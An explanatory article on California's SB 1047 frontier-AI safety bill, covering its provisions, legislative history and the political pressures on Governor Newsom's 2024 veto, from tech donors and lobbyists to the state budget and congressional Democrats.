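# Political pressures on Gavin Newsom's decision over SB 1047

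## What was SB 1047, and what choice did Newsom face?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test for catastrophic harm and take care to prevent it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it by wide margins at the end of August 2024. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it on 29 September.

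Congress had passed no comparable law, and by Newsom's count California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill would also have applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Signing it would therefore have set rules for much of the industry. Newsom gave policy reasons for vetoing it, but many of the people who had fought over the bill thought his real reasons were technology money, opposition from California Democrats in Congress, or his hopes for higher office. Judging those claims requires a fairly exact understanding of the bill, because its text only partly supports either side's description of it.

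### What the bill required

Training an AI model means running arithmetic operations to adjust the model's internal numbers, called its weights. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 of those operations and with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to a start-up that spent $20 million training a model of its own.

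SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

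Before training a model, a developer had to put protections against theft and misuse in place and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the tests the developer would run, the safeguards it would apply and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

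The developer also needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers, who publish a model's weights so that others can run and modify it, had objected to an earlier and wider version of this duty. In the final text it covered only training and the models and copies under the developer's own control, or, in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the models that firms "directly control". A company that had published its weights did not need a switch for copies on strangers' machines. Its duty of care did reach some of those copies, though, because the text extended that duty to "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. (The clause on fine-tuned copies reads oddly. It catches those that took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than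 $10 million, which on a literal reading leaves out the cheap ones.)

The bill also would have required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own outside any user's request. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had lighter duties, mainly to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

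The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules. They also protected employees who warned that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. The bill counted contractors and unpaid safety advisers as employees for these purposes. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

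The bill's legal core was a duty to take reasonable care, a familiar standard. In its analysis of an earlier version, the Senate Judiciary Committee cited existing California law that holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 spelled out what care meant for AI developers and let the Attorney General sue over a violation before anyone was hurt. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies building similarly powerful models. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold,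 that comes to about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations. The bill would also have set up a consortium to write a framework for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups computing power they could not afford. This provision would have taken effect only if a later budget funded it, although supporters often spoke as though the bill created the cluster itself.

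### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, after raising the idea the previous September in a placeholder bill, SB 294. The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to the roll calls in *Votes* (2024) by LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives the same Senate vote. Assembly committees also backed the bill, by 8 to 0 on 18 June and 9 to 1 on 2 July.

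On 15 August Wiener announced amendments that addressed some of the industry's criticism. They dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty of perjury. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against harm with a duty to take reasonable care. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The bill then returned to the Senate, where it had begun, for a concurrence vote on the Assembly's amendments. The Senate approved them on 29 August by 30 to 9. Support in the Senate had fallen by only two votes since May, but the number of no votes had risen from one to nine.

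Other sources differ from these official counts. CalMatters (2024), a news site that covers state politics, gave the Assembly vote as 48–15. Wiener's office gave it as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and gave the Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* gave 41–9. Assembly members may add or change their votes afterward as long as the outcome stays the same, which probably explains most of the differences. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so Engadget's figure looks like a count from the moment the bill passed.

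The bill reached Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September, and he had until 30 September to act on it. It was one of 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him as the session closed, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). He vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September.

### Sign, veto, or do nothing

Newsom could not change the bill, because the legislature had adjourned at the end of August and a California governor can strike individual items only from appropriations. He could sign it, veto it, or let it become law without his signature.

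Signing would have set Newsom against some of the largest companies in the field. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, with Anthropic and Elon Musk in cautious support. Signing would also have made him answerable for how the law worked. The Government Operations Agency is part of the governor's administration, and he would have appointed five of the nine members of the Board of Frontier Models, subject to Senate confirmation. If the rules had driven a company out of the state or failed to stop a disaster, his appointees would have had to explain it. He could have softened his approval with a signing message asking the legislature for changes the following year, as California governors often do.

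A veto meant rejecting a bill that had passed comfortably through a legislature his own party controlled. It would also invite the charge that he had done the industry's bidding, which one of the bill's sponsors made on the day of the veto. If an AI system later caused the kind of harm the bill described, he would be the governor who had rejected a precaution against it. The legislature could in principle override him by a two-thirds vote of each house, which the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) gives as 27 votes in the Senate.

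Newsom could also have done nothing. California has no pocket veto, so a governor cannot kill a bill by failing to act on it. Under the state constitution, a bill that the governor neither signs nor returns by the deadline becomes law without his signature. Governors sometimes let this happen to show that they dislike a bill but don't want to block it. Newsom would probably have gained little by doing so. The companies would have faced the same law and known that he could have stopped it, and the bill's supporters would have had no reason to thank him, so in practice he was choosing between signing the bill and vetoing it.

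### The reasons he gave

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill, he argued, ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He said that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to work on AI risk already under way at federal and state agencies and to more than a dozen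 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. He also committed to working with the legislature and outside experts on a way forward, including legislation.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts to help the state devise guardrails. According to Fortune (2024), AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, would lead the group. Its members also included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

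Wiener's reply was partly a complaint about timing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that he "would have welcomed this input from his office during the legislative process", when the bill could still be changed. He clearly implied that the governor's office did not discuss these objections with Wiener's while the bill was moving, though he did not say that it had refused to. The dates give the complaint some support, because the bill could be amended until late August and Wiener had just rewritten parts of it for other critics. But he cited no unanswered letter or declined meeting, and he was responding to the defeat of his own bill.

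### Three kinds of evidence about pressure

Explanations of the veto draw on recorded acts, participants' accounts and inferences about motive. Writers often do not distinguish between these, though they are not equally reliable.

A recorded act, such as a dated letter to the governor, a donation in a campaign-finance filing or a vote on the floor, can show that somebody pressed Newsom or had the means to, but not that he paid attention, still less that he would have signed the bill without that pressure. The veto message, also a recorded act, is conclusive evidence of the reasons Newsom gave but much weaker evidence of his actual reasons.

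Participants' accounts, such as Wiener's remark about the missing input, can reveal things that don't appear in any filing. But participants usually have a side, and each saw only part of what happened. An account deserves more trust if it goes against the speaker's interest, if an opponent tells the same story, or if the speaker gave it before the outcome was known.

Inferences about motive need the most care because they are often stated as fact. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the same press release from Senator Scott Wiener that the bill's failure "demonstrates the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". She may be right, but the veto alone is not proof, since a governor with no technology donors who thought training cost was a poor measure of danger would also have vetoed the bill. The case for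 her inference would be stronger if, for example, Newsom also vetoed unrelated bills the same companies disliked, or signed a bill built on the same cost and computing thresholds once the companies had stopped fighting it, because his policy objection to SB 1047 would not explain either action.

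## What influence did technology companies and investors have over Newsom?

Technology executives had helped fund Newsom's campaign to stay in office, technology companies lobbied his office, some of the industry's best-known figures were his friends, and California's budget relied on taxes paid by the industry's employees and shareholders. The donations are probably the weakest evidence that the industry influenced his veto, though critics tend to start with them. The industry's arguments and its place in the tax base look more important, and both could have influenced Newsom without his repaying a favour.

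### Donations and the 2021 recall

At the time of the recall, California ordinarily limited donations to a candidate for governor to $32,400 from each person or company, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Newsom could accept donations of any size for his campaign against the recall, because California treats the question of whether to remove a governor as a ballot measure and does not cap donations for or against ballot measures. The candidates to replace him, who were listed under a separate question on the ballot, had to keep to the usual limits, as the Hoover Institution noted in another article.

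The recall election fell on 14 September 2021, while Newsom was deciding which of that year's bills to sign. In KQED's *Newsom Staved Off the Recall*, Jessica Levinson, a former president of the Los Angeles City Ethics Commission, said the recall had shortened the road from donation to decision to "half a block". SB 1047 reached Newsom three years later, so her point about timing does not apply to it.

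More than half a dozen technology executives and investors gave over $100,000 each to keep Newsom in office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. The newspaper named Eric Schmidt, Reed Hastings, Andy Fang, Stanley Tang, Marissa Mayer, Jeffrey Lawson and Ron Conway. It had published some of the amounts during the 2021 recall campaign, in *These tech investors are spending big on either side of California recall*.

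The *Top Contributors List* (2022) from the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign-finance regulator, confirms the largest gifts, which were $3 million from Hastings and $1 million from Connie Ballmer. The list covers only the biggest contributors to each committee, so a gift of Conway's size to the main committee would not appear. It does show $95,000 from Schmidt to a smaller anti-recall committee. He also gave $100,000 to the main committee, according to a secretary of state filing reported in the Washington Examiner's *Gavin Newsom rakes in more Big Tech donations to stave off recall*.

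| Donor | Technology connection | Gifts against the recall | Source of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | $3 million | FPPC |
| Connie Ballmer | Wife of a former Microsoft chief executive | $1 million | FPPC |
| Priscilla Chan | Wife of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg | $750,000 | KQED |
| DoorDash executives and spouses | Fang and Tang co-founded the company | $500,000 together | KQED |
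| Laurene Powell Jobs | Widow of Apple's Steve Jobs | $400,000 | KQED |
| Ron Conway | Investor in start-ups | $200,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Marissa Mayer | Former chief executive of Yahoo | $200,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | $195,000 in two gifts | FPPC and Washington Examiner |
| Jeffrey Lawson | Former chief executive of Twilio | Over $100,000 | Los Angeles Times |

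(Earlier reports gave $200,000 for Powell Jobs. She presumably gave again.)

These are large sums for individuals but a modest share of the campaign's funds. KQED put the anti-recall total at $71 million, of which technology donors gave at least $3.8 million. Including Hastings, whom KQED counted under Hollywood, the technology total was about $6.8 million, a little under 10 percent. Labour unions gave at least $25.7 million, more than a third. On the other side, David Sacks, a technology investor who had given Newsom nearly $60,000 in 2018, spent more than $100,000 trying to remove him in 2021.

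Few of the donors can be tied to SB 1047. The most detailed news account of the politics behind the veto is a Politico article by Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit whose director they quoted, credits them by name in its notice *Politico* (2024), and the blog meetrajeshwar has a copy of the text in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. Of the people in the table, White and Korte name only Conway among the bill's opponents. Chan's husband runs Meta, which also opposed the bill, but that is weak evidence that her 2021 gift was connected to a bill introduced in 2024.

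Hastings, much the largest of these donors, shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a donation. He has long backed charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and in 2018 he gave $7 million to a committee supporting one of Newsom's Democratic rivals, according to CalMatters. Some commentators saw his gift to Newsom's anti-recall campaign as an apology. The Los Angeles Times' *Big donors helping Newsom fight California recall also have a big wish* (2021) reported that the California Teachers Association gave $1.8 million to the same campaign. The union has fought charter-school advocates for years, so Newsom could not have given both donors what they wanted on schools.

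His treatment of the unions is a better test of whether recall money bought decisions. Unions gave almost four times as much as technology donors, even when Hastings is counted as a technology donor. KQED reported that within weeks of the election Newsom had vetoed two bills that labour wanted, one giving farmworkers more ways to vote in union elections and another raising pay for workers on family leave. The vetoes show that he was willing to disappoint his biggest backers soon after they had helped him keep his job. They don't show that money had no influence, because he had also approved things unions liked, including a pay rise for prison guards earlier in the year. One could object that unions have nowhere else to go, whereas technology investors can give their money to another Democrat or to a Republican. That is a fair objection, but it concerns the hope of future donations rather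 than gratitude for past ones. Newsom could not run for governor again, so the future donations that mattered would mostly have been for a national campaign.

Campaign filings also do not include behested payments, the donations that companies make to charities or public bodies at an official's request. California requires officials to report them but sets no limit on their size. A full account of technology companies' payments connected to Newsom would include these as well as the gifts above.

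### The public campaign and the lobbyists

Investors led the public campaign against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, managed $42 billion of assets. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm had set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The firm claimed on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter from founders warning that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software.

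Wiener called the claim that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse of their models "categorically false". The claim arose from the bill's penalty of perjury, which applies only to someone who knowingly makes a false statement under oath. Wiener removed the penalty in August, but Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, still opposed the bill.

Other arguments from investors had more substance. In June, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz objected in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) that the bill made developers liable for what others did with their models. The bill then needed only an Assembly vote and Newsom's signature to become law. On 2 August the firm wrote to Wiener (a16z, 2024), calling his intentions laudable but arguing that the bill would hold back investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, was among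 the loudest critics. In December he told a conference that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation, according to *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024).

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies. As Transformer pointed out, both also owned stakes in OpenAI, and the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold weakens the idea that the bill would have burdened start-ups with paperwork. But start-ups still had an interest in the bill, because many build products on models whose weights larger companies publish. If Meta had stopped publishing weights for fear of liability, these start-ups would have lost something valuable even if the bill never applied to them.

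The big companies worked less visibly, often through trade associations. In the summer, an Assembly committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless Wiener amended the bill, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. According to Transformer, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to associations that did, though members don't necessarily agree with everything their associations do. Anthropic, for example, ended up cautiously supporting the bill. Wiener said at a public meeting that the big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", as reported in Transformer's *Wiener*. OpenAI went further than most and urged Newsom not to sign, arguing that the federal government should make the rules so that companies did not face a patchwork of state laws, as Fortune reported.

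The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies from January to June 2024. The money covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but do not divide the spending among them, so the amount spent on SB 1047 cannot be determined from the total. The period also ends more than two months before the bill reached Newsom's desk, so the figure excludes any lobbying during the weeks when the decision was his alone.

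The lobbyists' identities may matter more than their fees. White and Korte reported that opponents hired prominent firms and that some of the firms' principals had ties to Newsom, but they did not name any. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* stated that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, whom it called a Newsom confidant. Capitol Weekly's *Top 100*, a ranking of influential people in Sacramento, describes Kinney's work in the legislature and the governor's office before he co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors in 2019. He was also the friend whose birthday dinner Newsom attended at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant, during pandemic restrictions in 2020. But the claim that he worked on SB 1047 rests on a piece of advocacy, and it needs support from a lobbying registration or a news report before it can carry much weight. Even if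 the claim is right, it would suggest that Andreessen Horowitz got a hearing with Newsom, but not that the hearing led to the veto.

### What the veto letters asked for

In August and September the industry's associations wrote to Newsom. Eight groups signed the August letter from NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. They included the Bay Area Council, a regional business coalition, and the Chamber of Progress, which has Google, Meta and Amazon among its members. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent a letter on behalf of fourteen groups. Six days later the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) sent its own letter asking for a veto. The coalition was somewhat smaller than it appears from these letters, because the NVCA had already signed the California Chamber's letter and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had signed both joint letters.

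In a letter, NetChoice and its allies complained that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical" but said it would do real economic damage. They also objected that the bill's cost threshold depended on average market prices for cloud computing, although large customers negotiate their own prices. This objection has some merit, but the problem would have affected only the few developers spending close to $100 million on a model. They were less fair in suggesting that a state agency could redefine a covered model at will, since the final text gave the agency no power over the dollar thresholds.

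The Chamber's letter was angrier. It compared AI developers under the bill to an engine maker being held responsible for any dangerous vehicle that someone later built around the engine. It said developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse by others. SB 1047 required reasonable care, a much lower standard, though the duty extended to some modified copies of a model. The Chamber wrote that the August amendments had made only minor changes to the bill.

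In its letter, the Chamber complained that the bill relied on computing power and cost instead of capability. It said that treating size as a measure of risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper and more efficient models could still cause critical harm. Twenty-three days later, Newsom made essentially the same argument central to his veto message. The Chamber had also asked for rules on the uses of AI instead of its development, and had offered to support a bill the following year based on standards from the federal government's AI Safety Institute. Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored where and how a system was used, cited the same institute's work, and promised to pursue legislation.

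Newsom did not invent the objection that the bill left out small models after the fact. Business groups had put it to him in writing more than three weeks before the veto. A popular argument nevertheless holds that his veto message was insincere. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, claimed that the omission of small models was nobody's reason for wanting a veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi, argued that a lower threshold would not have made Newsom more likely to sign. Mowshowitz is probably right. The Chamber certainly did not want the state to regulate small models, and its complaint about them was a debating point.

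Newsom did not necessarily copy the argument from the Chamber. The Chamber began its case by quoting his warning at a Berkeley symposium earlier that year about the dangers of over-regulating AI. Its lobbyist knew his views and may have chosen arguments she expected him to like. Critics of computing thresholds had also been making the same argument for some time, so Newsom and the Chamber could both have taken it from them.

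Newsom rejected other industry arguments. OpenAI and the Chamber wanted the federal government to take the lead, but he left room for California to act alone. NetChoice's signatories called catastrophic harm theoretical, but he wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also left out the Chamber's warnings about tax revenue. Industry lobbyists seem to have given a governor who already leaned their way a reason he could defend in public, rather than dictated his message. If they had dictated it, they would surely have left out the parts about severe consequences for bad actors and not waiting for a catastrophe.

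The same companies also lobbied the legislature, where many members depend on donors too, and lost by wide margins. According to White and Korte, critics placed more of their hopes in Newsom with each vote. Legislators may have found it easier to vote for the bill because they expected him to stop it, so their votes don't prove that the lobbying was weak. But the companies had several chances to defeat the bill through lobbying before September and failed, so something about Newsom's own position made him easier to win over.

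After the veto, leading investors quickly thanked Newsom. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor and co-founder of LinkedIn, praised his "leadership", Tan said he was grateful, and Conway promised to work with him on a framework for responsible AI. Commentators on the other side saw the veto as proof of the industry's influence, and Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* described it as the product of an industry pressure campaign. The campaign is well documented, but the claim that it caused the veto is an inference from the outcome.

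### Friends and advisers

Newsom was close to the technology industry long before he became governor. He was a San Francisco supervisor and then mayor while technology companies were transforming the city. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore were guests at his 2008 wedding. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child and interviewed him on stage while SB 1047 awaited his decision. The Los Angeles Times reported these connections and also described Newsom's 2013 book, *Citizenville*, which opens with his embarrassment when Estonia's president told him that Estonians had been paying for parking by phone for years, while San Francisco was still boasting of the idea.

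The book suggests a different kind of influence from the one critics usually describe. Newsom had believed for over a decade that government was too slow to adopt new technology, and he had run a small business himself. He traces some of his interest in politics to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. With that history, he might well have distrusted a pioneering technology law without any friend asking him to. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, took a similar but hostile view of him when she said that "innovation" was his favourite word. Jim Wunderman, whose Bay Area Council had asked for the veto, told White and Korte approvingly that Newsom was trying to push AI forward and that the bill would have put the brakes on it. This description of Newsom is probably accurate, since a union leader and a business lobbyist agree on it.

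Newsom was also recruiting AI companies as partners in public programmes. In August 2024, the month the legislature passed SB 1047, he and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed an agreement to train students, educators and workers in AI, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Such agreements gave him an achievement to point to and a practical reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

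Supporters of the bill mention Conway more than any other individual. He is one of Silicon Valley's best-known early investors and has held stakes in Google, PayPal, Facebook and Airbnb. The Los Angeles Times reported that during the recall he gathered 75 technology leaders to denounce it. That may have helped Newsom more than the $200,000. Conway also gives heavily to national Democrats. Fortune (2024) put his donations to two funds connected with Kamala Harris at about $500,000. A later profile in Capitol Weekly's *Top 100* says that Conway rarely appears at the Capitol but that Newsom listens to him "on all things tech".

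Conway opposed the bill and had access to Newsom, but how he used that access is much less clear. Astral Codex Ten put him first among the people to whom Newsom owed favours, but said only that he "apparently" lobbied, and admitted to not fully understanding why he cared. His investments don't explain his opposition. According to Transformer, he had stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on the bill. He wasn't an established enemy of Wiener, the bill's author, either, and had supported both Wiener and Newsom in the past. None of these accounts describes a specific conversation in which he asked Newsom for a veto. It would be surprising if he had never raised the subject with Newsom, but that is a guess based on their relationship.

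### Fei-Fei Li's two roles

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", interviewed Newsom on stage in 2024. She later opposed SB 1047 in a Fortune opinion article, arguing that its shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. Newsom named her first in the expert group he announced with the veto, ahead of Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

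Li's claim about the shutdown requirement was at best out of date when Newsom made his decision, because the requirement in the final text did not cover copies beyond the developer's control. Transformer called the claim false. Open-source developers could still reasonably have worried about the bill's wider duty of care. Members of Congress repeated Li's criticism, which gave it a wider political audience than most academic objections receive.

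Li had also recently founded an AI start-up, World Labs. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that the company was worth a billion dollars and backed by Andreessen Horowitz, but that neither her article nor the politicians who relied on it had mentioned this. World Labs would have had a developer's duties under SB 1047 only if it had built a model above the bill's thresholds, so her direct financial interest may have been small. But readers weighing her criticism would want to know that the bill's fiercest opponent was funding her company.

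Supporters of the bill criticised the appointment. Teri Olle, whose organisation had sponsored SB 1047, told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to ask outspoken critics of the bill to design safety rules, and that she doubted anything meaningful would result. Li replied that the real irony would be to exclude the people who build AI, including academics and start-ups, from writing such rules. She said that if their involvement was a conflict of interest, so was the involvement of the big technology companies, which had long had the most say.

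Her reply is a good argument for including people like her, and experts on advanced AI with no connection to the industry would be hard to find. It is a less convincing answer to Olle, who objected to the choice of people who had campaigned against the bill. Including an expert who had supported the bill would have met that objection without excluding Li. Newsom announced the group on the day of the veto, so the appointment cannot have caused the veto. The appointment is better evidence of whose judgement he trusted. He regarded Li as a leading scientist, so hearing her objection to the bill may have influenced him more than hearing the same objection from a venture capitalist.

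Newsom's office denied that he was on the industry's side. His spokesman Bob Salladay said that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and could protect the public while encouraging innovation. Salladay pointed to the AI bills Newsom had signed that month, including limits on political deepfakes and protections for performers' digital likenesses. Dee Dee Myers, who ran the governor's business and economic development office, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody elsewhere in the country would say California had failed to regulate. These responses address the charge that Newsom did whatever technology companies wanted, but they don't show whether his closeness to the industry affected him on a bill where its largest companies had more at stake.

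### California's tax base

Any California governor, even one with no friends or donors in technology, would have had to consider the budget. The state's income tax rates rise steeply, reaching 13.3 percent on income above $1 million. California taxes capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at the same rates as wages. Technology workers often receive part of their pay in shares, and owe income tax on the value of those shares when they take ownership. A large part of the state's revenue therefore rises and falls with the stock market, particularly technology stocks.

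Suppose that a founder who paid almost nothing for her shares sells $100 million worth of them. At the top rate she owes California roughly $13.3 million. If the share price halves before she sells, the same number of shares brings in $50 million and the state collects about $6.7 million. If she decides to wait for a better price, it collects nothing from her shares that year. The company may have exactly as many customers and employees in all three cases, and nobody has left California. (The example is invented and ignores deductions, but the arithmetic is the same for real founders.)

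In 2021, soaring tax revenue let Newsom sign a budget with record funding for public schools, KQED reported. By the time SB 1047 reached him, the state had a deep deficit, a swing that White and Korte linked to booms and busts in technology. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told them that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry behind the sharpest swings in income-tax revenue. She also called him "actually quite risk-averse". This was her own interpretation, but it fits a governor facing a deficit.

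The California Chamber of Commerce warned Newsom in a letter that in "an incredibly challenging budget year" the bill could cost the state tens of millions of dollars in future tax revenue. That figure is oddly small, given that California spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the Chamber also predicted potentially devastating effects on the entire AI industry. The Chamber did not explain how it had arrived at the figure.

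There is also some evidence that investors did not expect the bill to do much damage. On 17 September the chance of SB 1047 becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. thezvi looked at the share prices of the companies most exposed to AI and found no substantial movement that day, and nothing major when markets opened after the veto. If traders had thought the bill would seriously harm the industry, Nvidia in particular should have risen as its chances fell. This evidence is rough, because other news was moving the same shares after the veto, and OpenAI and most AI start-ups had no public share price.

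Share prices also would not reflect California's loss of income tax if an AI company moved its staff to Texas and prospered there. SB 1047 appeared to give companies little reason to move, since it would still have applied to them if their headquarters were in another state. But executives do not always base such decisions on whether a particular law would still apply. Elon Musk, who supported the bill, had threatened to take companies out of California over other state policies. Newsom could have believed that SB 1047 would do little direct harm and still have worried that passing it would hurt the state's reputation.

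The strongest support for the budget explanation comes from someone defending Newsom. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, which had asked for the veto, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not consider the governor "too close to the tech community" and that the industry had often wished he had decided differently. O'Boyle had an obvious interest in saying so. But he added that Newsom was very mindful of how many of his constituents worked in technology, and of how much the state's budget and social safety net depended on the industry's health. O'Boyle was describing a form of influence that would have existed even if no technology executive had ever given Newsom money.

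## Why did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress oppose a state bill?

In August 2024, nine of California's 40 Democrats in the US House publicly opposed SB 1047. Eight wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it, and the ninth was Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker. They said that the science of testing AI models was too young for such a law, that the bill would damage open-source development and that Congress should make the rules. Supporters of the bill suspected that the members were influenced more by donations from technology companies or, in Pelosi's case, by her family's investments and her daughter's career. The members got some details of the bill wrong, but their stated reasons probably explain the group's opposition better than the alleged motives do.

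### The letters and statements

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the first to object. She was the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which deals with AI. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she wrote that she rarely commented on state legislation and had not expected this bill to move quickly, and she urged the legislature to set it aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

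Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that he had first heard of her concerns when the letter reached his staff, and offered to discuss the bill at any time. Her remark about speed puzzled him, because he had published an outline the previous September and the bill had since passed five committees and the full Senate. The dates support him, though a member of Congress could easily overlook a state bill until it came close to passing.

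Ro Khanna, whose district includes Santa Clara, issued a statement on 13 August, which Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces. He agreed that AI needed legislation and said he appreciated the bill's intention. But he thought the bill as written would be ineffective and punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses. He wanted lawmakers to start with clear labels on AI-generated products, followed by stronger privacy rules and antitrust law.

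The letter to Newsom followed on 15 August. Its eight signatories were Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley, while the others came from San Diego, the Los Angeles area, Orange County and the Sacramento area. They told Newsom that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. Wiener announced his amendments the same day, so parts of the bill they were criticising were already due to be removed.

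In her own statement on 16 August, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful", The Voice of San Francisco reported. She recommended Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill and noted that the legislature was considering many other AI proposals. Wiener answered that every large AI developer had already promised to run the tests the bill required.

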